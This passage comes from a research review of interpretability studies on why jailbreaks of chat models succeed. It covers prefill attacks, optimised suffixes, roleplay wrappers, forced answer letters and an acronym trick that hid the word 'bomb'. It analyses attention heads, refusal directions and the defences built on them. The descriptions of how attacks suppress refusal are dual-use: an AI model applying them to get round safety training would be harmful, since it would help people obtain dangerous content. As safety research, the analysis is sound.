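For prefills, a better place to look for a competing drive is among the attention heads that are active once the forced words are in place. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines these heads in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It compares two inputs that contain the same harmful request and the same compliant phrase, and differ only in where the phrase is placed. The models typically refused when the phrase was inside the user's turn, but complied much more often when it came after the marker that ends that turn, which makes it a prefill.

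The team first used path patching, a form of activation patching that they applied to one head at a time. They describe copying from the jailbreak run into the refusing run, and give each head this score:

score = KL(refusing run, jailbreak run) − KL(refusing run, patched run)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Deng and colleagues interpret a high score as showing that the head moves the prediction back towards refusal. However, the score does not match the procedure they describe. A head that made no difference would leave the patched run identical to the refusing run, so the second term would be zero and the head would get the highest possible score. The formula would make sense if they had copied from the refusing run into the jailbreak run, so the text may describe the direction wrongly.

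This matters less because the team used the score only to select ten heads for a second test. In that test, they set the output of each selected head to zero under attack. If more attacks then succeeded, they called the head a safety head, and if fewer succeeded, a continuation head. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat when they removed three heads at a time.

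| Set of requests | No heads removed | Safety heads removed | Continuation heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 34.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 75.0 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

Removing random heads made almost no difference, so the effects are specific to the continuation and safety heads. But the continuation heads account for only a modest part of the attack's success, since attacks on AdvBench still succeeded 70 percent as often without them. The effect looked much larger when the team multiplied the heads' output by five. Attack success on AdvBench rose from 16 to 64 percent with three continuation heads amplified and fell to 4 percent with three safety heads amplified. Removing heads is a better guide to their role in an ordinary attack, where they operate at normal strength, although other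 heads may partly compensate for their loss.

Deng and colleagues also tested what the safety heads contribute, using a version of the reply-inversion task in which "Yes" means that a request is harmful. Removing the safety heads from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat reduced the share of AdvBench requests that the model identified as harmful from 89 to 51.5 percent, so these heads seem to support the recognition of harm. Removing them also made the attack more successful. If the heads affect refusal through recognition, this suggests that the harm signal still influences LLaMA's decision during the attack and so is not completely down-weighted.

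In Qwen, by contrast, removing the safety heads left recognition at 97.1 percent, while multiplying their output by five reduced it to 44.6 percent. The team interprets this to mean that Qwen's safety heads mainly produce refusals, so amplifying them interferes with answering "Yes". The term "safety heads" therefore covers heads that help detect harm in the other model and heads that help act on it in Qwen. The competition between the two groups of heads in Qwen is weak evidence about the harm signal itself.

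The team then turned the contest into a defence. For each new token, they ran the model normally, once with amplified safety heads and once with amplified continuation heads, and combined the resulting token scores z:

z = z_normal + α · (z_safety − z_continuation)

In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, this defence reduced attack success on MaliciousInstruct from 58 to 10 percent, while the same procedure with random heads reduced it only to 53 percent. The heads are clearly useful for controlling the model, but the formula adds one influence and subtracts the other, so the defence would work even if the attack had reduced the weight of the harm signal.

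### Refusal and forced answer letters

A competing drive does not have to come from an attack. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied an ordinary instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a public set of 3,668 questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They also created open-ended versions by removing the answer options, and ran each one eight or ten times to measure how often the models refused.

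The models refused many of the open-ended questions but almost none of the multiple-choice ones. Their multiple-choice answers were about as accurate for questions they usually refused in open-ended form as for questions they never refused. So Llama could retrieve the answers to questions it mostly refused.

To find the cause, Epifantsev and colleagues took questions that Llama usually refused and varied the instructions while keeping the answer options the same. They measured refusal as the probability that the reply would start with "I", because 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals started that way and only 1.7 percent of its other replies did. This probability was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options, and between 0.34 and 0.52 when the prompt also said that the question was multiple-choice. Adding the instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about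 0.05, with no clear difference between placing the instruction in the system prompt and in the user's turn.

If the drive to produce a letter overrides refusal, removing that drive should bring refusal back. The team disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the scores of the four letters. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64, and the refusal measure rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling ten random heads in the same layers had little effect. In Qwen3-8B, the correct letter was much harder to suppress, and the refusal measure stayed near zero.

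A measure of 0.05 is still far from 0.5, and the model is still far more likely to reply with a letter. The change looks larger on the log-odds scale, where it goes from about −4.9 to −2.9, two fifths of the way to even odds. The competing drive was also still largely present, since the correct letter kept most of its probability. The small recovery is therefore not strong evidence against override. The Qwen result is even weaker evidence, because the intervention barely lowered the letter's probability.

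But the recovery is not strong evidence for override either. If the answer letters lose probability, other tokens must gain it, so "I" can become more likely even if nothing has strengthened the refusal. Losing the correct letter alone would raise the refusal measure only to about 0.012, but the disabled heads supported all four letters, so the gain could be larger. To show that refusal had returned, the researchers would need to compare "I" with other tokens that aren't answer letters.

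The activations raise a bigger problem for override. At layer 11 of Llama, activations for questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the similarity fell to between 0.035 and 0.038, close to the 0.03 of benign requests. The heads that Epifantsev and colleagues disabled are in layers 24 to 31. A model computes its layers in order, so these heads cannot have caused the low similarity at layer 11. Something had already diluted the refusal signal or kept it from forming by that layer.

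This reading concerns refusal, and the team did not measure harmfulness separately. Llama may have recognised the harm at the question's own tokens without turning it into a refusal, which would be closer to down-weighting. It may instead have treated an exam question as less harmful from the start, which would be closer to a damaged signal. An early competing drive could also explain the result, but it would have to be something other than the ten heads.

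### Why a competitor is not enough

Finding a component that pushes towards compliance shows that a competing drive exists, but the model may also have become less sensitive to harm, because an attack can strengthen the drive and weaken the harm signal's influence at the same time. In the illustrative equation, if an attack raises the push to comply from 0 to 4 and lowers the weight of harm from 8 to 5, refusal at h = 0.95 falls from 99 to about 10 percent. Removing the push completely would bring refusal back to 85 percent. A researcher could easily take this recovery as proof of override, although the harm signal has lost more than a third of its weight.

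The opposite mistake is also possible, because Deng and colleagues define continuation heads by their effect on attack success. If a head drew attention away from the harm signal, the signal would have less weight at later stages, and disabling the head would restore refusal, so they would classify it as a continuation head. Their test cannot distinguish a head that promotes compliance from one that reduces the harm signal's influence.

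None of these studies measured how steeply refusal rises with harm while the competing drive is active. The studies of toxic concepts and continuation heads did not vary how harmful the requests were. Epifantsev and colleagues came closest. They grouped questions by how often the model refused the open-ended versions. In Llama, the refusal reading at layer 11 rose from group to group for open-ended questions, but was about the same across groups when the model had to answer with a letter. If the harm signal had kept its usual influence until the later competition, some of that rise should have remained. However, the groups were based on the model's own refusals, not an independent measure of harm, and the corresponding readings in Qwen3-8B were too weak and noisy to confirm the pattern.

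## The view that the harm signal is given less weight

If an attack reduces the weight of the harm signal, the signal should still be strong at the request's tokens but weaker where the model starts its reply. Researchers have therefore looked at the last tokens of the prompt, which are the chat-template tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. Nearly all of this evidence comes from attacks that modify the prompt. A prefill leaves the activations on these tokens unchanged, so it could only reduce the signal's weight later, while the model processes the forced words.

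### Attention shifts from the request to the attack

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues described one way the harm signal could be given less weight. They added a suffix of optimised tokens to harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B, a small chat model. Compared with a random suffix of the same length, it sharply reduced the refusal direction in the activations at the end of the prompt. The eight attention heads that contributed most to this direction also gave less attention to the request and more to the suffix. If these heads produce the refusal direction using information from the request, the same harm signal would then lead to less refusal. The analysis covered only one suffix in one model.

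*Attention Slipping* covers four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each head, it adds up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the request, just before the model generates the first word of its reply. It then compares this share with and without the attack:

attention rate = share with the attack / share without the attack

The researchers optimised suffixes for 100 AdvBench requests. During optimisation, the median attention rate in Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3, and the rate also fell in the other three models. Any added text dilutes attention, which may explain why the rate began below 1. But the suffix stayed the same length throughout, so length can't explain the further drop to 0.3.

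The researchers found the same pattern for attacks that use a template or a long series of example dialogues. They replaced part of the text in these attacks with a placeholder. The more of the original text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention went to the request.

These results are correlations, and the median covers all heads, including many that may have nothing to do with refusal. The researchers also reduced attack success with a defence that concentrates attention on fewer tokens of the prompt. They suggest that the attention may concentrate on the request, which would restore refusal, or on the attack text, which would leave too little attention on the request for the model to give a useful answer. Only the first explanation would support the down-weighting view.

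Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested whether this attention affects the outcome. They used attention knockout on 1,000 successful suffix attacks in Gemma2-2B to stop the template tokens from attending to the suffix, and almost every attack failed. Cutting the suffix's links to other parts of the text only occasionally stopped an attack. For most suffixes, blocking the template tokens' attention to the suffix still stopped over 60 percent of attacks when the researchers also forced the reply to open agreeably, so losing an agreeable first word was not the whole reason the attacks failed. In the reverse test, they took what attention had added at the template tokens during a successful attack and copied it into a failed attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

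These experiments show where the suffix acts, but not whether it outweighs the harm signal or reduces its weight. Cutting the link removes the suffix's contribution and also returns some attention to the request, so refusal should come back under either explanation.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last template token. If Y is everything that attention adds to this token in one layer, and Y_G is the part that comes from a group of tokens G, then:

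dominance of G = (Y_G · Y) / (Y · Y)

The scores of all the groups add up to 1. Optimised suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix, and suffixes that worked on more requests scored higher. In one example, the request's score fell from about layer 7 onwards.

A low dominance score for the request is consistent with down-weighting, but a large contribution from the suffix can also produce one. Suppose the request adds a component of length 1 and the suffix adds one of length 3 at right angles to it. Y · Y is then 1 + 9 = 10, so the request scores only 0.1, although its contribution still has length 1. The lower attention rates in *Attention Slipping* make some real loss of weight seem likely, but the dominance score does not measure how much.

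The comparison suffixes included a handwritten jailbreak instruction, which was less dominant than the optimised suffixes, so attacks in ordinary language may work differently.

### Matched requests in roleplay attacks

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* examines attacks in ordinary language. The researchers took 520 requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests, and wrote a benign counterpart for each that kept the topic, grammatical form and requested format but removed the harmful aim. They gave both versions to four open models, first as plain requests and then inside each of four roleplay texts. Depending on the model and dataset, the models refused 41 to 99 percent of the harmful requests when they were plain, but on average 0 to 10 percent when they were in a roleplay.

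For the internal measurements, the researchers kept the requests that a model refused in plain form. They divided them into reversed refusals, which the model no longer refused in the roleplay, and retained refusals, which it still did. They averaged the activations over the request's tokens and, separately, over the template tokens that introduce the reply. For each place and layer, they then computed the contrast between harmful and benign requests, without the roleplay (r) and with it (δ):

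r = average(harmful, plain) − average(benign, plain)

δ = average(harmful, roleplay) − average(benign, roleplay)

score = (δ · r) / (r · r)

The published formula also adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. The score is 1 if the roleplay leaves the contrast unchanged, 0.5 if the contrast is halved, and 0 if none of it remains along the original direction. The score is called harmfulness retention when measured at the request and refusal transfer when measured at the start of the reply. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers.

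| Model | Dataset | Request, refusal reversed | Request, refusal retained | Reply start, refusal reversed | Reply start, refusal retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AdvBench | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvBench | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | AdvBench | 0.76 | none | 0.07 | none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
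| Gemma-2-9B | HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-14B | HarmBench | 0.88 | none | 0.09 | none |

Qwen3-14B refused nothing in the roleplays, so it has no scores for retained refusals. In the other three models, the scores at the request are similar whether the refusal was reversed or retained. The scores at the start of the reply are much lower, and they are lowest where the refusal was reversed.

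### Why a lost contrast suggests down-weighting

The formula in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* contains a subtraction that allows an inference about override and down-weighting. The paper does not use the scores to choose between the two, or claim to have found how the contrast is lost.

Suppose that at the start of the reply, a plain benign request produces activations m and its harmful counterpart produces m + d. The plain contrast r is then d. Under pure override, the roleplay adds the same push p to both:

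δ = (m + d + p) − (m + p) = d

The push cancels out, so the score stays at 1 however strong the push is. If the roleplay instead reduces the harm component to a fraction k of its former size, δ is k·d and the score is k. The scores of 0.09 to 0.14 for the three models with both groups on AdvBench would then mean that the roleplay had removed roughly nine tenths of the contrast. A push that acted more strongly on harmful requests would also lower the score, but that counts as down-weighting.

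The inference assumes that the push does not change d. But because of normalisation, a large shared push can reduce what later layers add to the harm component, so an attack that began as pure override could have reduced the contrast by the last quarter of the layers. Simple rescaling is probably not the full explanation, because it would shorten the contrast without changing its direction. On AdvBench, the contrast at the start of the reply shrank to between 17 and 29 percent of its plain length, but it also changed direction, with a cosine similarity to the plain contrast of only 0.29 to 0.53.

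A bigger problem is that the researchers grouped the requests by outcome. In the reversed group, the model refuses the plain harmful request and usually answers the benign one, but in the roleplay it refuses neither. Any part of the activations that reflects the coming refusal must therefore differ less between harmful and benign requests in the roleplay, whichever explanation is right. In the illustrative model, strong override shrinks the gap between the refusal rates at h = 0.95 and h = 0.1 from 89 percentage points to 3, so activations that tracked only the probability of refusal would score about 0.03, even though w is still 8.

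The retained refusals are therefore better evidence for down-weighting than the reversed ones. In the retained cases, the model still refuses the harmful request and usually answers the benign one, as it does without the roleplay, so a change in outcome cannot explain why the AdvBench scores at the start of the reply are only 0.26 to 0.30. However, refusals may begin with different words in a roleplay, which could change the direction of the contrast without weakening the harm signal. The scores also show that a model can lose about 70 percent of this contrast and still refuse.

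Some of the retained groups are very small. Llama-3.1-8B retained only 4 AdvBench refusals in one roleplay and 64 in another. To check whether the small groups affected the result, the researchers excluded them and measured both groups against the same plain contrast, taken from a separate set of requests. Retained refusals still scored 0.22 to 0.45 higher.

For Llama and the Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short standard system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, so these models' scores combine the effects of adding the roleplay and removing the message. Gemma's template does not accept system messages, so its prompts did not differ in this way, yet its scores show the same pattern. The system message is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but Gemma's scores do not show how much it contributed in the other models.

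The high scores at the request are less informative than they look, because only the roleplay text before the request could have lowered them. The part of each roleplay text that comes after the request cannot affect the request's activations, for the same reason that a prefill cannot. Another weakness is that nobody independently validated the benign counterparts, and at least one still contains a harmful request.

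When the researchers added the missing contrast back, this often restored refusal, so the contrast can influence the outcome regardless of how it was lost.

A separate experiment tested parts of the roleplay texts individually. Averaged over Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5, the refusal rate was 78 percent without a roleplay, 64 percent with only the scenario, 65 percent with only the closing instructions, and 24 percent with both. If each part lowered the log-odds of refusal by a fixed amount, as under override, both together should have left about 48 percent. If each instead multiplied the weight of harm by a fixed fraction, the illustrative model with b = −3 predicts about 50 percent. Neither simple version fits, possibly because of saturation. One part may have brought many requests close to the refusal threshold without visibly changing the refusal rate, so the second part then had a large effect.

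### Heads that attacks suppress

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the components where the signal weakens. They used requests that Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B refused in plain form but answered under attack. Out of about 10,000 attacks, only 176 on Llama-3 and 378 on Llama-2 qualified. For each attention head in the early and middle layers, they measured how strongly its output at the end of the prompt pushed towards the refusal direction.

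The attacks had opposite effects on two groups of attention heads. In 21 heads of Llama-3 and 20 of Llama-2, the push towards refusal was weaker under attack than for the plain harmful request. More than 60 percent of these heads were in the first four layers. In 17 other heads of Llama-3 and 19 of Llama-2, mostly in the middle layers, the push was stronger under attack. Activations that normally accompany a harmful request can therefore persist in the middle layers even when the model complies.

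Yin and colleagues tested the suppressed heads by subtracting the refusal direction from their output while the model processed plain harmful requests. Compliance rose from about zero to 99.5 percent in Llama-3 and 83.7 percent in Llama-2, compared with only 4 and 10 percent when they did the same to an equal number of random heads. The suppressed heads can clearly control refusal. But subtracting the refusal direction is closer to adding a signal against refusal than to giving the harm signal less weight.

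The team also traced each head's score to individual tokens. Under attack, the tokens of the original request contributed about equally to both groups of heads, with medians within 0.15 standard deviations of zero. The difference between the groups came from the wording of the attack, which had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the suppressed heads and +1.5 in the others.

At this stage, the attack looks more like override, because its own wording makes the model less likely to refuse. The harm signal may still have lost weight, since the attack text also takes attention away from the request. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare how much the request's tokens contribute with and without the attack.

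The other heads, which contribute positively, may be detecting text typical of jailbreaks rather than the harmfulness of the request if their activation comes mostly from the attack's wording. Putting the same attack text around harmless requests would help distinguish these possibilities. The team also used a refusal direction from the tokens after the request, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly refusal, so the activation that persists may be an unfinished refusal rather than a separate harm signal.

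Suppressing these heads during attacks reduced the average size of activations in the middle layers by 14 percent in Llama-3 and 18 percent in Llama-2, so other components must also sustain these activations.

### Attention in runs that comply and runs that refuse

If an attack succeeds because the model attends less to the request, attention to the request should fall more when the model complies than when it refuses. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tested this idea with four kinds of jailbreak text and two harmless wrappers. They started with 200 AdvBench requests and, for each model, kept only those it refused without added text, leaving 198 for Qwen2.5-7B, 130 for Llama-3.1-8B and 32 for Mistral-7B.

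The jailbreak texts drew attention away from the request, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. How widely the heads spread their attention did not distinguish the two outcomes either. This is evidence against the simple account that the amount of lost attention determines whether the model complies.

The result does not directly contradict the other attention studies, because it concerns different tokens. Gautam and colleagues measured how much the request's tokens attended to the added text, while Arditi and colleagues, Ben-Tov and colleagues, and *Attention Slipping* measured attention from the end of the prompt. A model could process the request the same way in both kinds of run and still carry less of it to the start of the reply. A shift in the few heads that contribute to refusal could also disappear in an average over many heads.

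In a second experiment, Gautam and colleagues sampled 100 replies to one jailbreak prompt from each of three models. The prompt was identical each time, so the attention within it was too. A loss of attention there therefore could not explain why a model complied in some replies and refused in others. It could still have made refusal less likely, with random sampling determining which replies complied.

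Linear probes on activations from one to ten tokens into the reply predicted well whether the model would refuse or answer in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but less well in Mistral-7B. This is weak evidence about the cause, because by then the model had already processed the opening words of the refusal or answer.

The team also intervened on heads that influenced compliance. Changing what these heads attended to, or scaling their output up or down, had weak and inconsistent effects. Completely removing the output of the top-ranked heads reduced compliance with harmful requests and left responses to benign ones almost unchanged. This shows that some heads are important to the attack, but, as with the continuation heads that Deng and colleagues removed, it does not show whether they promote compliance or draw attention away from harm. The weak effect of changing attention is evidence against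 a loss of attention to harm as the explanation, although the changes may have been too small to restore that attention.

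## The view that the model is only continuing the text

A model partway through a compliant reply may no longer be deciding whether to refuse, though override and down-weighting both assume that it is. Developers train chat models to open with a refusal when a request is harmful. Once a reply has opened in some other way, the model may predict the next word as it would for any text. This is the second step in Wei and colleagues' explanation, and it applies most directly to prefill attacks.

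### Safety training in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence for this view in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call safety training shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and they tested for this by comparing the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models.

For their key measurement, they took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 write a harmful answer to each. They then gave a chat model and its base model the same request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and compared the two models' predictions for token k:

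KL(k) = sum over all tokens v of p_chat(v) · ln(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

The result is 0 if the chat model and its base model make identical predictions. In both model families, it was much higher for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. Later in the answer, the chat model therefore predicts text much as its base model does, as passive continuation requires.

A low value does not rule out a contest between the harm signal and the push to continue, though. Suppose that at some point in the answer, the base model gives words of refusal a probability of 0.01 percent and the chat model gives them 1 percent. Safety training has then raised the log-odds of refusal by 4.6, which is a large effect, but it adds only about 0.04 to the sum. If the push to continue is stronger, the harm signal could keep much of its influence and hardly show up in this measurement.

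Qi and colleagues argue that training gives a model little reason to learn anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example replies do not start a harmful answer and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and these rarely start harmfully once the model has learned to open with a refusal. In the extreme case, a model could give the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0, and the rest of the answer a probability of 1 given that word. The whole answer would then have a probability of 0 × 1 = 0, but forcing the first word would make the model produce the rest.

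Ordinary continuation can also produce refusals. Forcing the base models to open with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6 to 2.1 percent in Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent in Gemma. These models had no safety training, so they were presumably just continuing a text that had begun as a refusal.

The prefill results fit the passive view less well. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42 percent of requests when its response began with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and for 57 percent when it began with 40. In the other 43 percent, it did not continue harmfully even after 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Safety training may not explain all of these cases, because the Llama base model, without any prefill, also gave no harmful answer to about 31 percent of the requests.

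The team then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover from a harmful start. They wrote 256 examples in which a reply begins with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then turns into a refusal, and mixed these with harmless instructions. After this training, the prefill attack succeeded on only 3 to 5 percent of requests at every length they tried. An attack that adds an optimised suffix to the prompt still succeeded on 19 percent of AdvBench requests, down from 66 percent. So few examples would hardly be enough to teach a model what harm is, so the information was probably already available in the middle of a reply before this training. The result does not show whether the harm signal had been outweighed at that point or had no influence there, because training could have strengthened an existing influence or created a new one.

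*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar dependence on training. It measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe reply in three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, a standard method that learns from pairs of better and worse replies scored 3.3 on average, and a staged version of the training scored 9.0. Models trained with the staged version also resisted prefill attacks better. The standard method's score shows that ordinary training has some effect on later tokens, so "shallow" is a matter of degree.

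A model can also hold information about harm deep in a reply without expressing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn into the middle of a reply. A linear probe could read harmfulness clearly from the inserted tokens, and more clearly the longer the reply was. The reply's own tokens gave a much weaker reading. This would be expected if the model assesses harm mainly where a reply is about to start and carries little of that assessment into the tokens that follow. However, a damaged or down-weighted harm signal would explain the weak reading just as well.

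### Cutting the reply's attention to the forced opening

None of these results shows what keeps a reply compliant once it has begun. Kwon tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by forcing an agreeable opening, then using attention knockout to stop the first nine generated tokens from attending to it in all layers and heads. Without the knockout, the opening received only about 8 percent of these tokens' attention on average. As a control, Kwon removed the same amount of attention to prompt tokens, which were chosen separately for each request because some template tokens receive far more attention than the opening.

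The more important comparison is with the base version of the model, which has no safety training and so no trained refusal for an attack to suppress. If the forced opening worked by suppressing refusal, cutting attention to it should matter much less in the base model. Kwon ran the same test on the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, but used an automatic check for harmful content because base models do not refuse. The table gives percentages of 100 harmful requests.

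| Attention removed | 1.5B chat model, refusal | 1.5B chat model, harmful content | 1.5B base model, harmful content | 7B base model, harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 51 | 64 | 68 |
| From early reply to opening | 24 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| From late reply to opening | 4 | 53 | 61 | 68 |
| Same amount, from early reply to prompt | 1 | 50 | 64 | 66 |

The early cut raised refusal by 21 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 30. The late cut and an early cut at half strength had no effect. The result was almost the same in Phi-3-mini, where refusal rose from 1 to 25 percent after the early cut and stayed at 1 percent in the control.

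The base models depended on the opening about as much as the chat model did. After the early cut, harmful content fell to 35 percent of its original level in the chat model, 39 percent in the small base model and 44 percent in the larger one. Kwon concludes that the opening's influence is mostly ordinary text prediction, and that a safety-trained model falls back on refusal when that influence is disrupted. The comparison is not exact, because the base models received plain text without a chat template, but the similarity is still good evidence that the influence does not depend on safety training.

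Tests with other openings support the same conclusion. When Kwon made replies to harmful requests begin by introducing a poem, the model produced no harmful instructions and almost never refused. When the replies began by announcing a fun fact, without agreeing to anything, the model also refused at most 7 percent of the time. A model can therefore stop refusing without being pushed towards answering the harmful request. However, these replies may have contained nothing harmful to refuse, so they are weaker evidence about what happens in the middle of a harmful answer.

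### A second route and a small pull towards refusal

After the early cut, which changed only attention, 18 percent of the chat model's replies still contained harmful content. A mechanism specific to safety could still operate in the MLPs. They have no direct access to the opening, but they process information about it that attention passes on.

Kwon first averaged the MLPs' output early in the reply, with and without the forced opening, and added the difference between the two averages back during the attack. In the 1.5B base model, this lowered harmful content from 68 to 48 percent, while a random change of the same size lowered it by about 4 points. In the chat model, it raised refusal from 3 to 47 percent. The chat result shows little because the difference comes from comparing replies that refuse with replies that comply. Adding it may therefore insert a refusal that some other part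 of the model had produced.

Kwon avoided this with a more careful version, which ran the model with the attention cut in place, recorded the input to each MLP in the early reply, and put only those inputs into an otherwise unchanged attack run. The probability of the next compliant token fell by 21 points in the chat model and 25 in the base model, compared with 7 and 5 in the controls. In both models, almost none of the lost probability went to words of refusal. The early MLPs therefore seem to help continue the text in the same way with or without safety training. Because the text was fixed, the test could have missed a weak tendency to refuse that builds up over several generated words.

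The attention cut itself did reveal a difference between the two models. Kwon calculated what share of the probability that the compliant continuation lost went to words that begin a refusal:

refusal share = gain in probability of refusal words / loss in probability of the compliant continuation

The share was 0.24 in the chat model and 0.03 in the base model. Kwon treats this as a small learned tendency to refuse on top of a mostly generic mechanism, and says the measurement cannot distinguish the return of a suppressed refusal from the model falling back on a familiar reply.

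The eightfold difference in shares is partly due to different denominators. The compliant continuation lost 5.6 points in the chat model and 17 in the base model, so refusal words gained about 1.3 points in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. But "small" may understate the pull, for the same reason that saturation hides effects in refusal rates. If refusal words started at 0.1 percent, a gain of 1.3 points would raise their log-odds by about 2.7. An average over many tokens can also hide the few places where a refusal becomes the most likely continuation.

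### What the attention cut leaves open

The cut cannot affect the first generated token, because the model computes that token from the activations at the last forced word, before any generated token exists that could attend to the opening. When the cut takes effect, the reply already contains one token beyond the forced words, chosen under the opening's full influence. The experiment therefore tests only how compliance continues, and something specific to safety could still happen when it starts.

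Cutting attention to the opening also only partly restores refusal. Even when Kwon did this throughout the reply, the model refused just 29 percent of requests, although harmful content fell from 51 to 3 percent. The replies stayed coherent by a simple check for repeated words, so many of them must have been neither refusals nor harmful answers. This fits the passive view, in which breaking the continuation need not lead to a refusal. It also means that the fall in harmful content is a poor measure of how much safety behaviour returned.

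The control also has a weakness, because it removed attention to the prompt, whereas the agreeable opening is the start of the sentence the model is writing. Without attention to that start, the model may fail to continue the sentence coherently, whatever it is about. Removing the same amount of attention from another recent part of a reply would show whether the effect is specific to the agreeable opening or would occur with any missing sentence start.

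In the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B, the result did not replicate cleanly. Under the attack, the model refused 24 percent of requests before the cut and 20 percent after it. Harmful content fell from 16 to 0 percent, compared with 23 percent in the control. But the late cut, which had done nothing in the smaller models, also reduced harmful content to 4 percent. Kwon considers this consistent with the passive view, since models may differ in what they do when a continuation breaks. If so, the view is compatible with refusal returning or not returning after the cut, and refusal rates can't be strong evidence for or against it.

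### Whether passive continuation excludes override

Kwon writes that a strong forced opening overrides the harm signal, and also that the dominant mechanism is passive. Both statements can be true. In the illustrative equation, the log-odds of refusal are b + w·h − a, and "passive" could describe either of two situations.

In one version of this view, ordinary text prediction supplies the push a, which outweighs the harm signal even though the signal keeps its usual weight w. This is override by something unrelated to safety. In the other version, the model never learned to let harm affect the middle of a reply, so w is close to 0 there. Refusal would then depend on harm as little as it does under complete down-weighting, but the attack would not have reduced w. It would have moved the model to a point in the text where w was already low.

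The base models are good evidence about where a comes from, but they provide no evidence about w because they have no trained refusal for the harm signal to drive. a works in the same way whether or not a refusal opposes it.

After the early cut, the 1.5B chat model refused 24 percent of harmful requests but only 1 of 24 benign ones, so harm does affect whether the model refuses once the opening has less influence. But a model that cannot attend to the opening of its reply is in some ways back at the start of that reply, where safety training did teach it to respond to harm. The result therefore doesn't show the value of w when the model can attend to the opening. In another experiment, Kwon left the opening in place and added a harm direction to the model's activations. This restored some refusals, which is better evidence that w is above 0.

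### Recognition in the middle of a sentence

Most of this evidence comes from small models and forced openings. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, processed one jailbreak. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initial letters of other words and asked how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and began to give instructions, but refused after its first full sentence.

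The team used a substitute model that replaces Haiku's MLPs with 30 million features, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influence each word of the output to form hypotheses about how Haiku produces it, then tested some of these by changing features in Haiku itself.

At first there was no harm signal to override. Haiku computed the letters separately and never combined them into the concept of a bomb before writing the word. Even after it wrote the word, features for harmful requests were at most about 30 percent as active as when someone asked the question openly. Haiku had apparently not connected the bomb with the request to make something. When the team strongly activated a feature for making bombs at that point, Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general never made refusal the most likely outcome.

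Haiku recognised the request when it restated it in its own words, "To make a bomb". Features for making bombs then reached roughly 80 percent of their level when the question is asked openly. Lindsey and colleagues describe "two competing tendencies" from this point, one to refuse and one to finish the explanation. The probability that Haiku would start a refusal at the next word was about 5 percent. One word into the instructions, about 30 percent of continuations still switched to a refusal. After the next word, Haiku was very likely to continue to the end of the sentence or clause, and it refused only then.

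The request was equally harmful throughout that sentence, and only how easily a refusal would fit the grammar changed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay partly to features that favour grammar and consistency, which keep a sentence going even after the model has detected that it should refuse. If that is right, the pressure to continue is generic, as in the passive view, but it competes with a harm signal that is present and takes effect at the next opportunity. A prompt that led Haiku to write without sentence breaks made the jailbreak somewhat more effective, as expected on this account.

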